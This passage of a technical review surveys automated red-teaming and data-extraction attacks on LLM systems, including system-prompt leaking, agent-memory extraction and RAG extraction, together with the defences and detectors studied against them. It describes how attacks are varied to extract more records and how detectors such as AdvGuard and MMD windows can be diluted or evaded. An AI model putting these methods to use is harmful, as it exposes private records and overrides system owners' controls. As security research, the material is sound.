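Other researchers get variety from lists of topics or goals. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a long list of goals and also converted an existing dataset into goals. They did not require any of the resulting requests to work as written. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attack generator that receives a specific goal and a suggested disguise with each request. Its attacks tended to use both, so the set was varied, unlike the queries in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, which a model wrote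 from a single instruction. A generator's input can therefore affect the variety of its output more than its training does.

Later work on extracting system prompts has moved from fixed lists of queries to search guided by feedback. Nayan and colleagues describe PLeak, which searches for effective queries on stand-in models, and LeakAgent, which trains an attacking model by rewarding leaks. In longer conversations, an attacker can also revise each query in response to the last answer. The queries in such an attack don't have to resemble one another, and some attacks succeed on the first attempt.

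### Why automatic generators repeat themselves

Feedback can reduce variety as well as increase it. Most of the evidence comes from red teaming, where developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Automated red teaming often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes attacks, is rewarded when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. The studies below tested attempts to elicit harmful output or hijack agents, not extraction, but rewarding success creates the same incentive in both cases.

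Prompt generators are usually trained to maximise expected reward. If one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, a generator that uses both equally often will succeed 85% of the time on average, while one that uses only the better prompt will reach 90%. The best policy under this objective is therefore to always send the same prompt, and *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) notes that generators trained this way tend to produce a single high-reward prompt.

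One remedy is to train the generator to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward, as *Stable-GFlowNet* does. It would then produce the better of the two prompts above 53% of the time and the other 47%.

The training procedure that Tava studied shows how repetition develops. The attacking model writes 16 attacks for the same goal, and each receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The procedure then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A successful attack gets no extra credit for using a new approach, and a promising attack that narrowly fails scores the same as nonsense. Once an approach starts to work, the model uses it more often, so that approach earns more of the later rewards.

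Tava ran this training three times with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, as the defender. The defender also learned from the successful attacks. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals. By the final check, the first of the eight succeeded on 58–85% of goals, up from 0–4%, and the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen by 37–39%. Just before that check, 13–21% of the attacks were near-duplicates of others on the same goal, up from 0–4.5%.

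In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. The attacks also grew longer, which accounts for part of the loss. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the loss to 28–32%. No run used a different reward, so the experiment cannot show how much of the narrowing came from rewarding success alone.

Two of the three runs lost almost the same amount of embedding distance but ended with different mixes of prompt families. At the end, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of the successes in one run and 32% in the other, where three other families had 17–30% each. Someone who saw only the distances would not have known that one attacker relied mainly on one approach while the other still used four.

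*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives a partial counterexample. The best of its trained models produced slightly less varied attacks than the untrained model, but among the trained models, the more successful ones produced more varied attacks. The generator's detailed inputs probably helped, since each request already named a different goal and disguise.

### How safety audits keep prompts varied

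Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI addressed repetition by choosing goals separately from writing attacks. Each goal had its own test of success, so an attack could not earn the full reward by achieving something else. The attacking model made several attempts in a row and received a higher reward when an attempt's style differed from that of earlier ones. It could easily have made its attempts differ by adding irrelevant text, so the researchers also penalised length. They multiplied the rewards together, so a low score on any one of them reduced the total.

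Their tests on jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo gave these results, where higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks:

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an untrained attacker | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Added reward for novelty, from earlier work | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
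| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. However, the success rate counts any unsafe answer. Beutel and colleagues also measured how often the attacks achieved their assigned goals, and found a rate of 15% for the version with one attempt and 3% for the versions with several. The attacks had become more varied in style, but they largely failed to address the topics meant to make them different. The researchers also found that the attacks from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their better diversity score.

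*GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a later OpenAI red-teaming system, reports that attacks found early in the system's training did not always work on other models. The paper takes this as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies for different targets. This is indirect evidence of variety, because a minor change in wording can also stop an attack from working on another model.

ToxiPrompt trains a prompt generator for variety before training it for success. In the first stage, Lee and Lee reward the generator only for novelty, comparing each prompt's wording and embedding with those of the other prompts in the same batch. In the second, they reward it mainly for prompts that draw toxic answers from a target model, but still give some reward for novelty. A penalty keeps the generator close to its first-stage behaviour at the start of the second stage, then gradually weakens.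 They choose the final version by the harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity, which is low if either is low.

Against Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, ToxiPrompt had a self-BLEU of 0.03 and a toxicity score of 0.65, compared with 0.23 and 0.61 for CALM, the best of four earlier methods. The harmonic mean of toxicity and one minus self-BLEU was 0.78 for ToxiPrompt and 0.68 for CALM. A method based on sampling in proportion to reward did worse than CALM on both measures, with a self-BLEU of 0.43 and a toxicity score of 0.57. When Lee and Lee removed or replaced parts of ToxiPrompt, including the paraphrasing in the first stage and the gradual relaxation in the second, both diversity and toxicity fell.

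These results show that a generator can vary its wording more without succeeding less often. Besides self-BLEU, Lee and Lee report Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are unique, which was 0.95 for ToxiPrompt and at most 0.65 for the other methods. Both measures compare only wording, so a thousand rewordings of one idea could score well on both, and the results don't show whether ToxiPrompt found more approaches than the other methods.

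He and colleagues found signs of this problem in two other red-teaming systems, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both include measures against repetition. RL-Hammer can reward differences in wording or embeddings, but its developers had reported that it earned these rewards by changing letter case and phrasing, or adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same approach. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, but does so less once an attack works.

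He and colleagues tested whether more successful attacks make better training material for a defence. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on 560 tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and exposed both copies to three new kinds of attack. The strongest succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another training method or another model, but the gap in all three was only one or two tasks.

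The researchers argue that many of the extra successes applied a familiar approach to a new task. To test this, they measured how well the approaches in each collection accounted for attacks of a kind that neither system had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's soon stagnated or declined, even as both kept collecting successful attacks.

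PIPETTE, their own system, gives successful attacks an extra reward when the approaches already found cannot explain them. The researchers regularly update the list of known approaches, so the generator gains little by repeating a recently discovered one. PIPETTE's score on the same test reached about 0.6. A language model does the grading in both training and the test, so the generator may have learned to satisfy the grader as well as to find new approaches. After the full PIPETTE training, adaptive attacks succeeded on 0–10% of test tasks across three models. But PIPETTE also changes how the defending model learns from the attacks, so their greater variety may explain only part of that result.

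## When more variety helps and when it lowers success

Varying the prompts helps an attacker little if the model doesn't reveal the records they retrieve. In an attack on stored records, the number extracted depends on how many different records the queries retrieve and how often the model reveals a retrieved record. A prompt that differs a lot from one that works may retrieve new records but lack whatever made the model reveal what it retrieved.

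Suppose an attacker sends 20 queries to the clinic's assistant, which passes three records to the model for each, or 60 in all. The queries in one set overlap in topic. They retrieve the same 30 records twice each, and the model discloses a retrieved record 90% of the time. The queries in a more varied set retrieve 60 different records, but they are less well built, and the model discloses a record only 45% of the time. If each retrieval gives an independent chance s of disclosure, and the queries retrieve a given record r times, the expected number of records recovered is

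Σ [1 − (1 − s)ʳ], summed over all the records reached.

The overlapping set recovers 30 × (1 − 0.1²), or 29.7 records. The more varied set reaches twice as many records but recovers 60 × 0.45, or 27.

Multiplying reach by the disclosure rate would give 27 for both sets. The overlapping set does better because it tries every record twice, so overlapping queries are useless only when the model discloses everything it retrieves. Attackers who copy a model's abilities face a related trade-off, because prompts disguised to avoid detection can produce a worse surrogate.

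### Reach and disclosure in an agent's memory

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* measured how many stored requests an attack retrieved separately from how many the agent revealed. Its attack, MEXTRA, targets agents that store earlier users' requests and retrieve a few as examples for each new task. A language model writes a batch of differently worded prompts that all ask for those stored requests. The researchers tested 30 prompts on two agents running on GPT-4o, each with 200 records in memory. One agent answers clinicians' questions about health records and retrieves four stored requests per prompt. The other shops online and retrieves three. The researchers also tested looser versions in which the model writing the prompts had either no explicit requirements or no examples.

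| Agent | Version | Records reached | Records disclosed | Efficiency | Prompts that disclosed all they retrieved | Prompts that disclosed something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Main | 55 | 50 | 42% | 83% | 83% |
| Health | No requirements | 61 | 39 | 33% | 43% | 47% |
| Health | No examples | 40 | 29 | 24% | 47% | 47% |
| Shopping | Main | 27 | 26 | 29% | 87% | 90% |
| Shopping | No requirements | 27 | 25 | 28% | 67% | 70% |
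| Shopping | No examples | 32 | 8 | 9% | 0% | 57% |

On the health agent, prompts written without the requirements reached 61 records, compared with 55 for the main version, but the agent disclosed only 39 of them (64%), compared with 50 (91%). The contrast is sharper on the shopping agent, where the prompts written without examples reached the most records and obtained the fewest. Looser guidance did not always reach more records. On the health agent, the version without examples reached only 40.

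The overlap between prompts made up for some failures. In the main test on the health agent, nearly half of the 55 records came up more than once, which probably explains how 83% of the prompts could extract 91% of the records. The success rates in the table also overstate how often a single query would succeed, because the researchers ran each prompt up to three times, stopping when the agent disclosed everything it had retrieved. Thirty prompts could therefore mean as many as 90 queries.

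If each of n prompts retrieves k records, the attack can extract at most n × k records. This maximum was 30 × 4 = 120 for the health agent and 30 × 3 = 90 for the shopping agent. The efficiency column shows the number of records disclosed divided by this maximum. In the main test, the health agent disclosed 70 fewer records than its maximum. It retrieved five of those 70 without disclosing them. The other 65 were lost because prompts kept retrieving the same records, so more varied prompts could have helped this attack far more than better disclosure.

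Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, ran a similar test with five models and found an even clearer case. On the health agent's memory, every model disclosed all 55 records that the prompts reached, so the yield was limited only by how many records the prompts reached. When the agent retrieved six records per prompt instead of two, the maximum number of records the prompts could reach tripled from 60 to 180, but the number they did reach only doubled, from 34 to 68.

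Varying the prompts helps much less when the document store is small. Huang and colleagues also tested a store of five documents, from which each query retrieved two. Thirty queries make 60 retrievals, so they reach all five documents without special effort. Without the part of the attack that varied the prompts, the share of prompts that leaked something rose from 75% to 96% on one model and from 60% to 100% on another. The full attack scored 98% and 80% on the same two models in the main experiment, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

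### Variety that the retriever responds to

Prompts can differ in ways that don't affect which records the retriever returns. The health agent normally ranks stored requests by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Rewording or lengthening a prompt changes this number and can bring up different records. Rewording has little effect when the agent uses cosine similarity instead.

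In the MEXTRA experiments, switching the health agent from edit distance to cosine similarity, computed with a small embedding model, reduced the number of records disclosed from 50 to 20. Switching the shopping agent from cosine similarity, its usual measure, to edit distance raised the number from 26 to 46. Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference between two rules that both compare wording. Their prompts reached 57 of the shopping agent's records when it ranked them by edit distance and 43 when it ranked them by shared words. All five models disclosed every record the prompts reached.

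An attacker who knows how the retriever ranks records can use that knowledge to vary the prompts. With 50 prompts on the shopping agent, this raised the number of records retrieved from 58 to 79 under edit distance and from 35 to 84 under cosine similarity. Under cosine similarity, though, the agent did not disclose many of the additional records. The researchers say this happened because the material added to the prompts weakened their request for the stored text, and because the prompts overlapped less in what they retrieved, so each failed prompt lost records that no other prompt had retrieved.

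As the health agent's memory grew from 50 records to 500, the number of records leaked rose from 31 to 59, but the share leaked fell from 62% to 12%. The larger memory could look more dangerous if a report gave only the number, or safer if it gave only the share.

Low disclosure can also indicate that the agent works badly. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o in the shopping agent, 93% of the prompts extracted something, but none extracted everything the agent had retrieved, and the total fell from 26 records to 17. With Llama, the agent completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with around 40% with GPT-4o.

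Each of the two agents has a single memory shared by all its users. Keeping each user's records separate would limit what an outsider can reach, however varied the prompts, but the study leaves this for future work. The study also discusses removing personal details from requests before storing them, although this may make the records less useful as examples.

### Six attacks on document systems

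The benchmark by Qi and colleagues covers more attacks and defences than the memory studies. Besides the medical questions and the Enron email, it includes a *Harry Potter* collection and encyclopaedia entries about Pokémon. The researchers ran six attacks on all four datasets, with and without each of four defences.

Three attacks use randomly chosen content. RandText has a language model write random sentences, RandToken joins random tokens, and RandEmb builds queries whose embeddings resemble those of sentences from Wikipedia. The other three adapt to what they have already obtained. DGEA aims each query at a region of the embedding space far from the records recovered so far. CopyBreak alternates between exploring new regions and looking for text next to what it has recovered. IKEA uses ordinary-looking questions and favours topics that have produced answers. Every attack except IKEA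 adds the same instruction to reproduce the retrieved text.

Qi and colleagues measured retrieval and generation separately. If Rₜ is the set of records that query t retrieves and D* is the set the attacker wants, then

retrieval effectiveness = |(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_T) ∩ D*| / (|R₁| + |R₂| + … + |R_T|).

The denominator counts every retrieval, including repeats. Generation effectiveness measures how closely the answers match the retrieved records, with one version for wording and another for meaning. A combined measure divides the number of wanted records that the model reproduced closely enough by the total number of retrievals.

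For example, if ten queries retrieve 30 records and 18 of them are distinct and wanted, retrieval effectiveness is 60%. If the model reproduces nine of those 18, combined effectiveness is 30%.

The benchmark's success rate is the share of queries that retrieve at least one record the attacker wants and get an answer that a judging model considers informative. This criterion is loose because an ordinary patient's question can also meet it if the attacker would accept any record in the store. A high success rate may therefore partly reflect the assistant working as intended.

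DGEA had the highest retrieval effectiveness without a defence, but this result depends on the attacker knowing which embedding model the target system uses. DGEA plans its queries with an embedding model, and its retrieval effectiveness fell sharply when the target used a different one. IKEA and CopyBreak, which write natural-language queries, did about as well either way. Keeping the embedding model secret may therefore protect a system against DGEA but not against the other two attacks.

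The storage format also affected the results. Every attack did worst when documents were cut into fixed-length pieces with 20% overlap, partly because different pieces then contain some of the same text. Storing facts as short triplets, each linking two entities by a relation, let the attacks extract more private information per token retrieved.

### Unequal gains from more varied queries

Because queries that avoid the records already found can still resemble one another, Qi and colleagues added a requirement that each new query also differ from the earlier ones. These are the average retrieval effectiveness scores across the four datasets:

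| Attack | Original | More varied | Original, with threshold | More varied, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | 11.7% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| RandToken | 20.3% | 25.1% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| RandEmb | 56.9% | 71.8% | 28.7% | 36.8% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 67.2% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 27.7% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 35.5% | 31.3% | 36.5% |

Making queries less similar to earlier ones helped every attack, but without a defence the gain ranged from 0.7 percentage points for RandText to 14.9 for RandEmb. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to how each attack builds its queries. RandEmb and DGEA optimise a query's embedding directly, so the researchers could add distance from earlier queries to the optimisation objective. For the other four attacks, they could only discard queries that were too similar and generate new ones. This helps little when a generator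 keeps producing nearly the same sentence, as RandText's does.

This explanation does not fit IKEA, which gained 11 points by discarding queries, more than DGEA gained by optimising them. IKEA starts from a list of different topics, so the questions that replaced rejected ones may have been more varied. DGEA already spread its queries widely and had less room to improve. CopyBreak deliberately targets text near what it has already found, which may explain why it gained so little.

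For every attack except IKEA, the more varied queries did worse with a threshold than the original queries did without one, so the threshold more than cancelled the gain from added variety. The table covers only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the more varied queries also made the model less likely to disclose the records, as happened with MEXTRA.

### What the four defences caught, missed and cost

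The input filter mostly blocked five attacks that choose their content differently but share an instruction to copy, which the filter detected. In effect, Qi and colleagues tested the filter on two families of prompts, those that ask for a copy and IKEA's, which ask ordinary questions whose text shows no intention to extract anything.

IKEA's questions don't request a copy of the retrieved records, which also limits what it obtains. The model answers in its own words and blends the records into one paragraph. In a further test on Vietnamese medical questions, DGEA's answers scored 99% for shared wording and IKEA's scored 2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IKEA, because the researchers compared its single paragraph with all the retrieved records joined together but matched DGEA's output to the records one by one. Even so, IKEA would be poorly suited to copying a long text word for word.

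A test for copied text can miss information disclosed in a paraphrase. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs from their experiments and found that 100 disclosed something useful to an attacker. Twelve of those 100 contained no exact match with a protected item.

Qi and colleagues do not report how many legitimate queries the filter blocked. Some users, such as a patient who wants the text of their discharge instructions, have good reason to ask for exact wording. The filter also adds a call to a language model before every retrieval.

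The similarity threshold was most effective against RandEmb and DGEA. DGEA moves each query away from the records it has already recovered, but its goal does not require the query to stay close to any other record. Plain top-k retrieval still returns the nearest records, however dissimilar they are. If the three nearest have similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19, a threshold of 0.3 removes them all. On the medical data, the scores for RandEmb and DGEA clustered around 0.2. CopyBreak and IKEA lost fewer records to the threshold because their scores centred on about 0.4.

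The pattern was similar in other languages. On Chinese medical dialogues, the threshold cut DGEA's retrieval effectiveness from 51% to 29% and IKEA's from 15.8% to 13.7%. On the Vietnamese questions, it cut DGEA's from 39.5% to 19.5% and IKEA's from 24.2% to 22.2%.

A legitimate question can also match a useful record weakly, for example when a patient describes a condition in everyday terms and the record uses clinical ones. Qi and colleagues do not report how many relevant records users lost as the threshold rose. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a threshold strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents still left an extraction rate of 24.6%. Raising the threshold until it stops such attacks could therefore make the system much less useful.

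The instruction not to reveal private text worked less well against IKEA than against the other attacks, because the answers IKEA drew out contained less text that the model would recognise as sensitive. Closed-weight models reproduced more text than open ones when an attack asked for it. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the closed models' greater skill at following instructions. The same skill can make a defensive instruction work better. When Huang and colleagues added a defensive instruction to tool-using agents, the share of prompts that leaked something from GPT-4o fell from 100% to 20% for leaks through a tool's output, but only from 99% to 46% for leaks through the information the model sent to the tool. Neither group measured how many legitimate requests the instruction led the model to refuse.

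Telling the model to summarise the retrieved records reduced copying by varying amounts. RandToken's score for shared wording fell from 100% to 4% on the Vietnamese questions, but only from 61% to 36% on the Chinese dialogues. Summarising also lowered the success rate of queries that had little to do with the records they retrieved, because those records contained nothing relevant to summarise. The defence makes the system less useful to legitimate users when they need details or exact wording that a summary leaves out, and the benchmark does not measure this effect.

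Qi and colleagues also tested a method outside their four main defences, called SAGE, which rewrites the whole store in advance so that the original text is not there to copy. On the *Harry Potter* and Pokémon data, it reduced the similarity between answers and records more than summarising or instructing the model did. Rewriting the 1,300 Pokémon entries cost about $1.60. They estimated that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days, so they did not test SAGE on the larger datasets.

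### When the ratio rises but the leak shrinks

IKEA's retrieval effectiveness rose from 24.5% to 31.3% when Qi and colleagues added the threshold. Retrieval effectiveness is a share of the records retrieved, and a threshold reduces the number retrieved, so IKEA may not have reached more records.

Suppose 100 queries retrieve 300 records, of which 75 are distinct and wanted, so the ratio is 25%. A threshold then removes 180 records. If 40 of the remaining 120 are distinct and wanted, the ratio rises to 33%, even though the number of distinct, wanted records has fallen from 75 to 40. In a store of 1,000 records, the attacker could now recover at most 4%, down from 7.5%. Queries that retrieve nothing do not lower the ratio, because they add nothing to its numerator or denominator. The benchmark does not give the counts behind IKEA's scores. IKEA also chooses its questions based on earlier answers,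 so the threshold may have changed what it asked.

For attacks whose ratio fell, the ratio can understate how much the threshold helped. For instance, if the threshold halved the number of records DGEA retrieved, the fall in DGEA's ratio from 60.9% to 24.0% would mean it reached about 80% fewer distinct records.

Coverage avoids this problem because its denominator, the size of the store, stays fixed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, measured it on three document systems, each with 500 pieces of text. They counted a piece as recovered only if the output was close to it in both wording and meaning. They gave two adaptive attacks up to 1,500 attempts each and started both with ten prompts on the store's subject. With no defence, one of the attacks, CopyBreak, recovered between 50% and 73% of the store, although it had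 reached only 26.5% on the ratio used by Qi and colleagues.

These figures are compatible, because an inefficient attack can still recover most of a small store with enough queries. CopyBreak recovered about 367 of the 500 pieces in the medical store. If it made all 1,500 attempts and each retrieved three pieces, those 367 would be 8% of everything retrieved.

Xie and colleagues compared four defences, averaging the results over the three systems and both attacks:

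| Defence | Text recovered, relative to no defence | Computation, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Summarising | 0.67 | 4.80 |
| RAGFort | 0.60 | 3.25 |
| CanaryRAG | 0.04 | 1.90 |

Reranking, which reorders and filters the retrieved text by its relevance to the query, barely helped. RAGFort separates topics more sharply in the index and limits the detail in answers. Summarising used almost five times as much computation and still left two-thirds of the leak.

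Summarising may have helped so little partly because there were so many attempts. Suppose a defence halves the chance of disclosure at each retrieval, from 90% to 45%. If the queries retrieve each record once, the attack recovers half as many records. If they retrieve each record four times, and the chances are independent, the share recovered falls only from almost 100% to 91% (1 − 0.55⁴). A defence that looks strong in a test with few queries may therefore do little against an attacker who can send many.

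Xie and colleagues designed CanaryRAG, which puts random marker strings into the retrieved text and stops any answer that contains one. Legitimate answers should not contain these markers. A second run of the model checks whether the user's query is suppressing them. With both checks, the system detected 99% of ordinary attacks and 94–96% of attacks by people who knew about the markers. It wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of legitimate queries and had almost no effect on answer quality.

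CanaryRAG's markers are designed to reveal copying, and Xie and colleagues did not test them against ordinary-looking questions like IKEA's. They argue that paraphrased answers are too far from the original text for an attacker to reconstruct the store. That limit is reasonable for protecting a proprietary text collection, but a clinic also has to protect individual facts about its patients, which a paraphrase can reveal.

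## Detecting varied prompts as a group

A filter that reads one query at a time has very little evidence to work with. Suppose a detector gives every query a suspicion score. Legitimate queries average 0, extraction queries average 0.2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector catches only about 7% of extraction queries. Averaging the scores of 100 queries from one sender reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. With false alarms still at 5%, the detector catches 64% of attackers, and with 400 queries it catches 99%.

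The gain is smaller in practice because ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence. But judging each query separately also makes frequent users more likely to be wrongly blocked, because any query they send could trigger a block by mistake.

The detectable pattern in a group of queries depends on how the attacker varies them. Reworded requests for the same system prompt are often unusually similar in meaning. Queries meant to copy a model's abilities may have little in common, but as a batch they can still differ from normal customer queries. The AdvGuard detector looks for clusters of related queries within a session, one user's continuous series of queries. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy compares a whole traffic window, from one user or many, with past legitimate traffic.

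### How AdvGuard follows a session

Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard to protect system prompts. It checks each query before the model receives it and has access only to the queries, not to the answers or the system prompt. It can therefore recognise behaviour typical of an attack, but it cannot detect whether anything has leaked.

AdvGuard first runs each query through a single-prompt classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on known extraction prompts. The classifier gives the query a risk score between 0 and 1, and AdvGuard blocks the query if the score is above 0.8.

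AdvGuard adds each query that passes to a graph of the session, as a point. It computes the query's embedding, finds the most similar earlier query and links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 80th percentile of the similarities between each of 10,000 varied legitimate queries and its second-closest neighbour. Repeated rewordings of one request form a growing cluster, while unrelated queries, such as one about a recipe and one about a tax form, stay unconnected.

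AdvGuard then adds up the similarities on all the links in each cluster C:

s(C) = Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over all linked pairs of queries i and j in C.

A cluster with links of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores their sum, 2.4. Grubbs' test, a statistical test for outliers, checks whether the highest score is implausibly far above the average, given how much the scores vary. This worked better than a fixed cut-off. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the false positive rate was 6.7% with Grubbs' test and 49.6% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

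A large cluster can still be harmless, such as when a user repeatedly asks for changes to the same letter, so the last stage examines the cluster's shape. Five questions joined by four links of 0.8 each have a total of 3.2 whether they form a chain, with each question linked to the one before it, or a star, with the last four all linked to the first. To distinguish these shapes, AdvGuard builds a second graph in which every link becomes a point, and two points are connected if their links share a question. The chain becomes four points with three connections, and the star becomes four points with six. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines the value at each point with those of its neighbours, then classifies the cluster. The network learned from labelled examples which patterns tend to accompany attacks, and neither shape is suspicious in itself. If it classifies a cluster as an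 attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

### What AdvGuard caught

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack families into five collections of legitimate queries, with one attack query for every nine legitimate ones. AdvGuard's recall, the share of attack queries it detected, was 91.1–100%, and its false positive rate was at most 3.4%. Against LeakAgent, which trains a model to write the attacks, AdvGuard's recall was 94–99.5%, compared with about 71% for the ready-made filter LLM Guard. The comparison favours AdvGuard because the researchers had trained it on extraction attacks but used LLM Guard as released.

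Conversations are a harder test, since people naturally ask follow-up questions. When attack queries were mixed into three collections of conversations, AdvGuard still had 100% recall and wrongly flagged 1.3–3.4% of legitimate queries. With the other stages removed, the single-prompt classifier had 69% recall and wrongly flagged 18.3% of legitimate queries from WildChat. Adding the statistical filter raised recall to 100% and cut the false positive rate to 6.7%, and adding the graph classifier cut it to 3.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from grouping the queries rather than from the graph classifier.

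Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a test that mixed all four attack families into WildChat, AdvGuard caught 98% of attack queries and flagged 3.4% of legitimate ones. At those rates, 1,000 queries that include 100 attacks would produce 98 correct alarms and about 31 false ones. If only one query in 1,000 were an attack, about 97% of the alarms would be false. A false alarm from the graph classifier also does more harm than one from an ordinary filter, because it ends the session instead of blocking one message.

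Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on unfamiliar attacks by training it four times, each time holding out one of the four attack families for testing. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms, probably because the graph classifier receives only the similarities and links between queries, so unfamiliar wording has little effect. However, all four families produce many related queries. A family whose queries had little in common would not form a large cluster to classify, and the researchers acknowledge that AdvGuard may be less sensitive to queries in very different styles.

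They also placed AdvGuard in front of four open models and ran LeakAgent and PLeak, both of which revise their queries in response to earlier results. With no defence, the attacks reconstructed the system prompt exactly in 73–95% of cases. With AdvGuard, they did so in at most 1%, and the reconstruction contained the whole prompt in 1–9%. Partial leaks were more common. On one model, AdvGuard lowered the shared-wording score of LeakAgent's reconstructions from 0.94 to 0.52 out of 1. With PromptKeeper, a defence that inspects the model's answers, the score was 0.34. Both attacks learn from refusals, but nobody had redesigned them with knowledge of AdvGuard, so the results describe attackers who do not know how the detector works.

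The first 30 related queries remain a weak point because only the single-prompt classifier can stop them, and one query that gets through can be enough for an attack to succeed. The classifier caught 95–99.7% of attack queries in five separate tests on other collections of prompts, but only 69% among conversations. At that lower rate, about nine of the first 30 would reach the model.

AdvGuard's design assumes that every query passes through it and can be matched to its session. It does not cover coordination between accounts or sessions, or attacks hidden in retrieved documents or tool output. Nayan and colleagues expect that spreading an attack over several identities would require extra queries, but they did not measure how many. They also suggest that the approach could be extended to detect attempts to copy a model's abilities. These would be harder to detect because the attacker has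 good reason to ask unrelated questions.

### Comparing a traffic window with ordinary use

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, address the copying of abilities directly. Their detector converts the queries in a traffic window into embeddings and measures how far the window as a whole differs from past legitimate traffic. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares a batch of m legitimate embeddings x with a batch of n incoming embeddings y:

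MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j, and the last over every pairing of an x with a y. The function k measures similarity, and is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD² is therefore the average similarity within the legitimate batch, plus the average similarity within the incoming batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0. If the averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, MMD² is 0.3 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.3.

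The formula also shows why a diluted attack is hard to detect. If attack queries make up a share ρ of the window and the rest are ordinary queries, the expected value of MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of attack queries alone. The 0.3 in this example falls to 0.003 when attack queries make up 10% of the window and to 0.00075 when they make up 5%.

Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only legitimate traffic. They drew 1,000 random pairs of legitimate batches, computed MMD² for each pair and used the 95th percentile as the threshold. They then compared each incoming window with 20 legitimate batches and averaged the scores. The measured false positive rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% this threshold might suggest, mostly because an average of 20 comparisons fluctuates less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With one comparison per window instead of 20,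 the rate was 5.3%.

The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack queries and legitimate queries, using windows of 1,500 queries. The detector flagged 59.0% of windows in which attacks made up 5% of the queries, 93.7% at 10%, and 100% at 25% and above. In tests on five of the combinations, detection at 5% fell from 74.4% with 1,500 queries per window to 1.2% with 100. Large windows also delay detection, which matters when attacks are short. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each extraction attack in their benchmark a standard budget of 1,000 queries. If a detector monitored only that attacker's account, the attack would end before the first 1,500-query window filled.

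The average of 59.0% also covers results ranging from 4% to 100%. In the two hardest combinations, the attack queries came from Wikipedia text and the legitimate ones from sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. In one of the two easiest, the attacker also used Wikipedia text, but the legitimate queries were film reviews. The detector picks up differences in content, which can have causes other than extraction.

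A long attack gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm. If each window had a 4% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, the first alarm would come after 25 windows on average, or 1,875 queries into the attack. An alarm is useful evidence of an attack only if legitimate windows trigger alarms far less often.

### PRADA and SEAT

Judging queries together is an older idea than large language models. *PRADA* (2018) introduced a detector for image classifiers that compares one client's successive queries. For each new image, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model assigned to the same class. The researchers expected these distances to roughly follow a bell curve in ordinary use. An attacker who generates artificial images at controlled distances produces spikes instead. PRADA therefore applies a standard test for a bell curve and raises an alarm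 when the fit is poor.

On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120–140 queries and a much slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. Detection was more difficult on a model that recognises traffic signs, because a car approaching a sign sends a series of nearly identical pictures. The setting that detected all four attacks on that model also raised many false alarms on such series.

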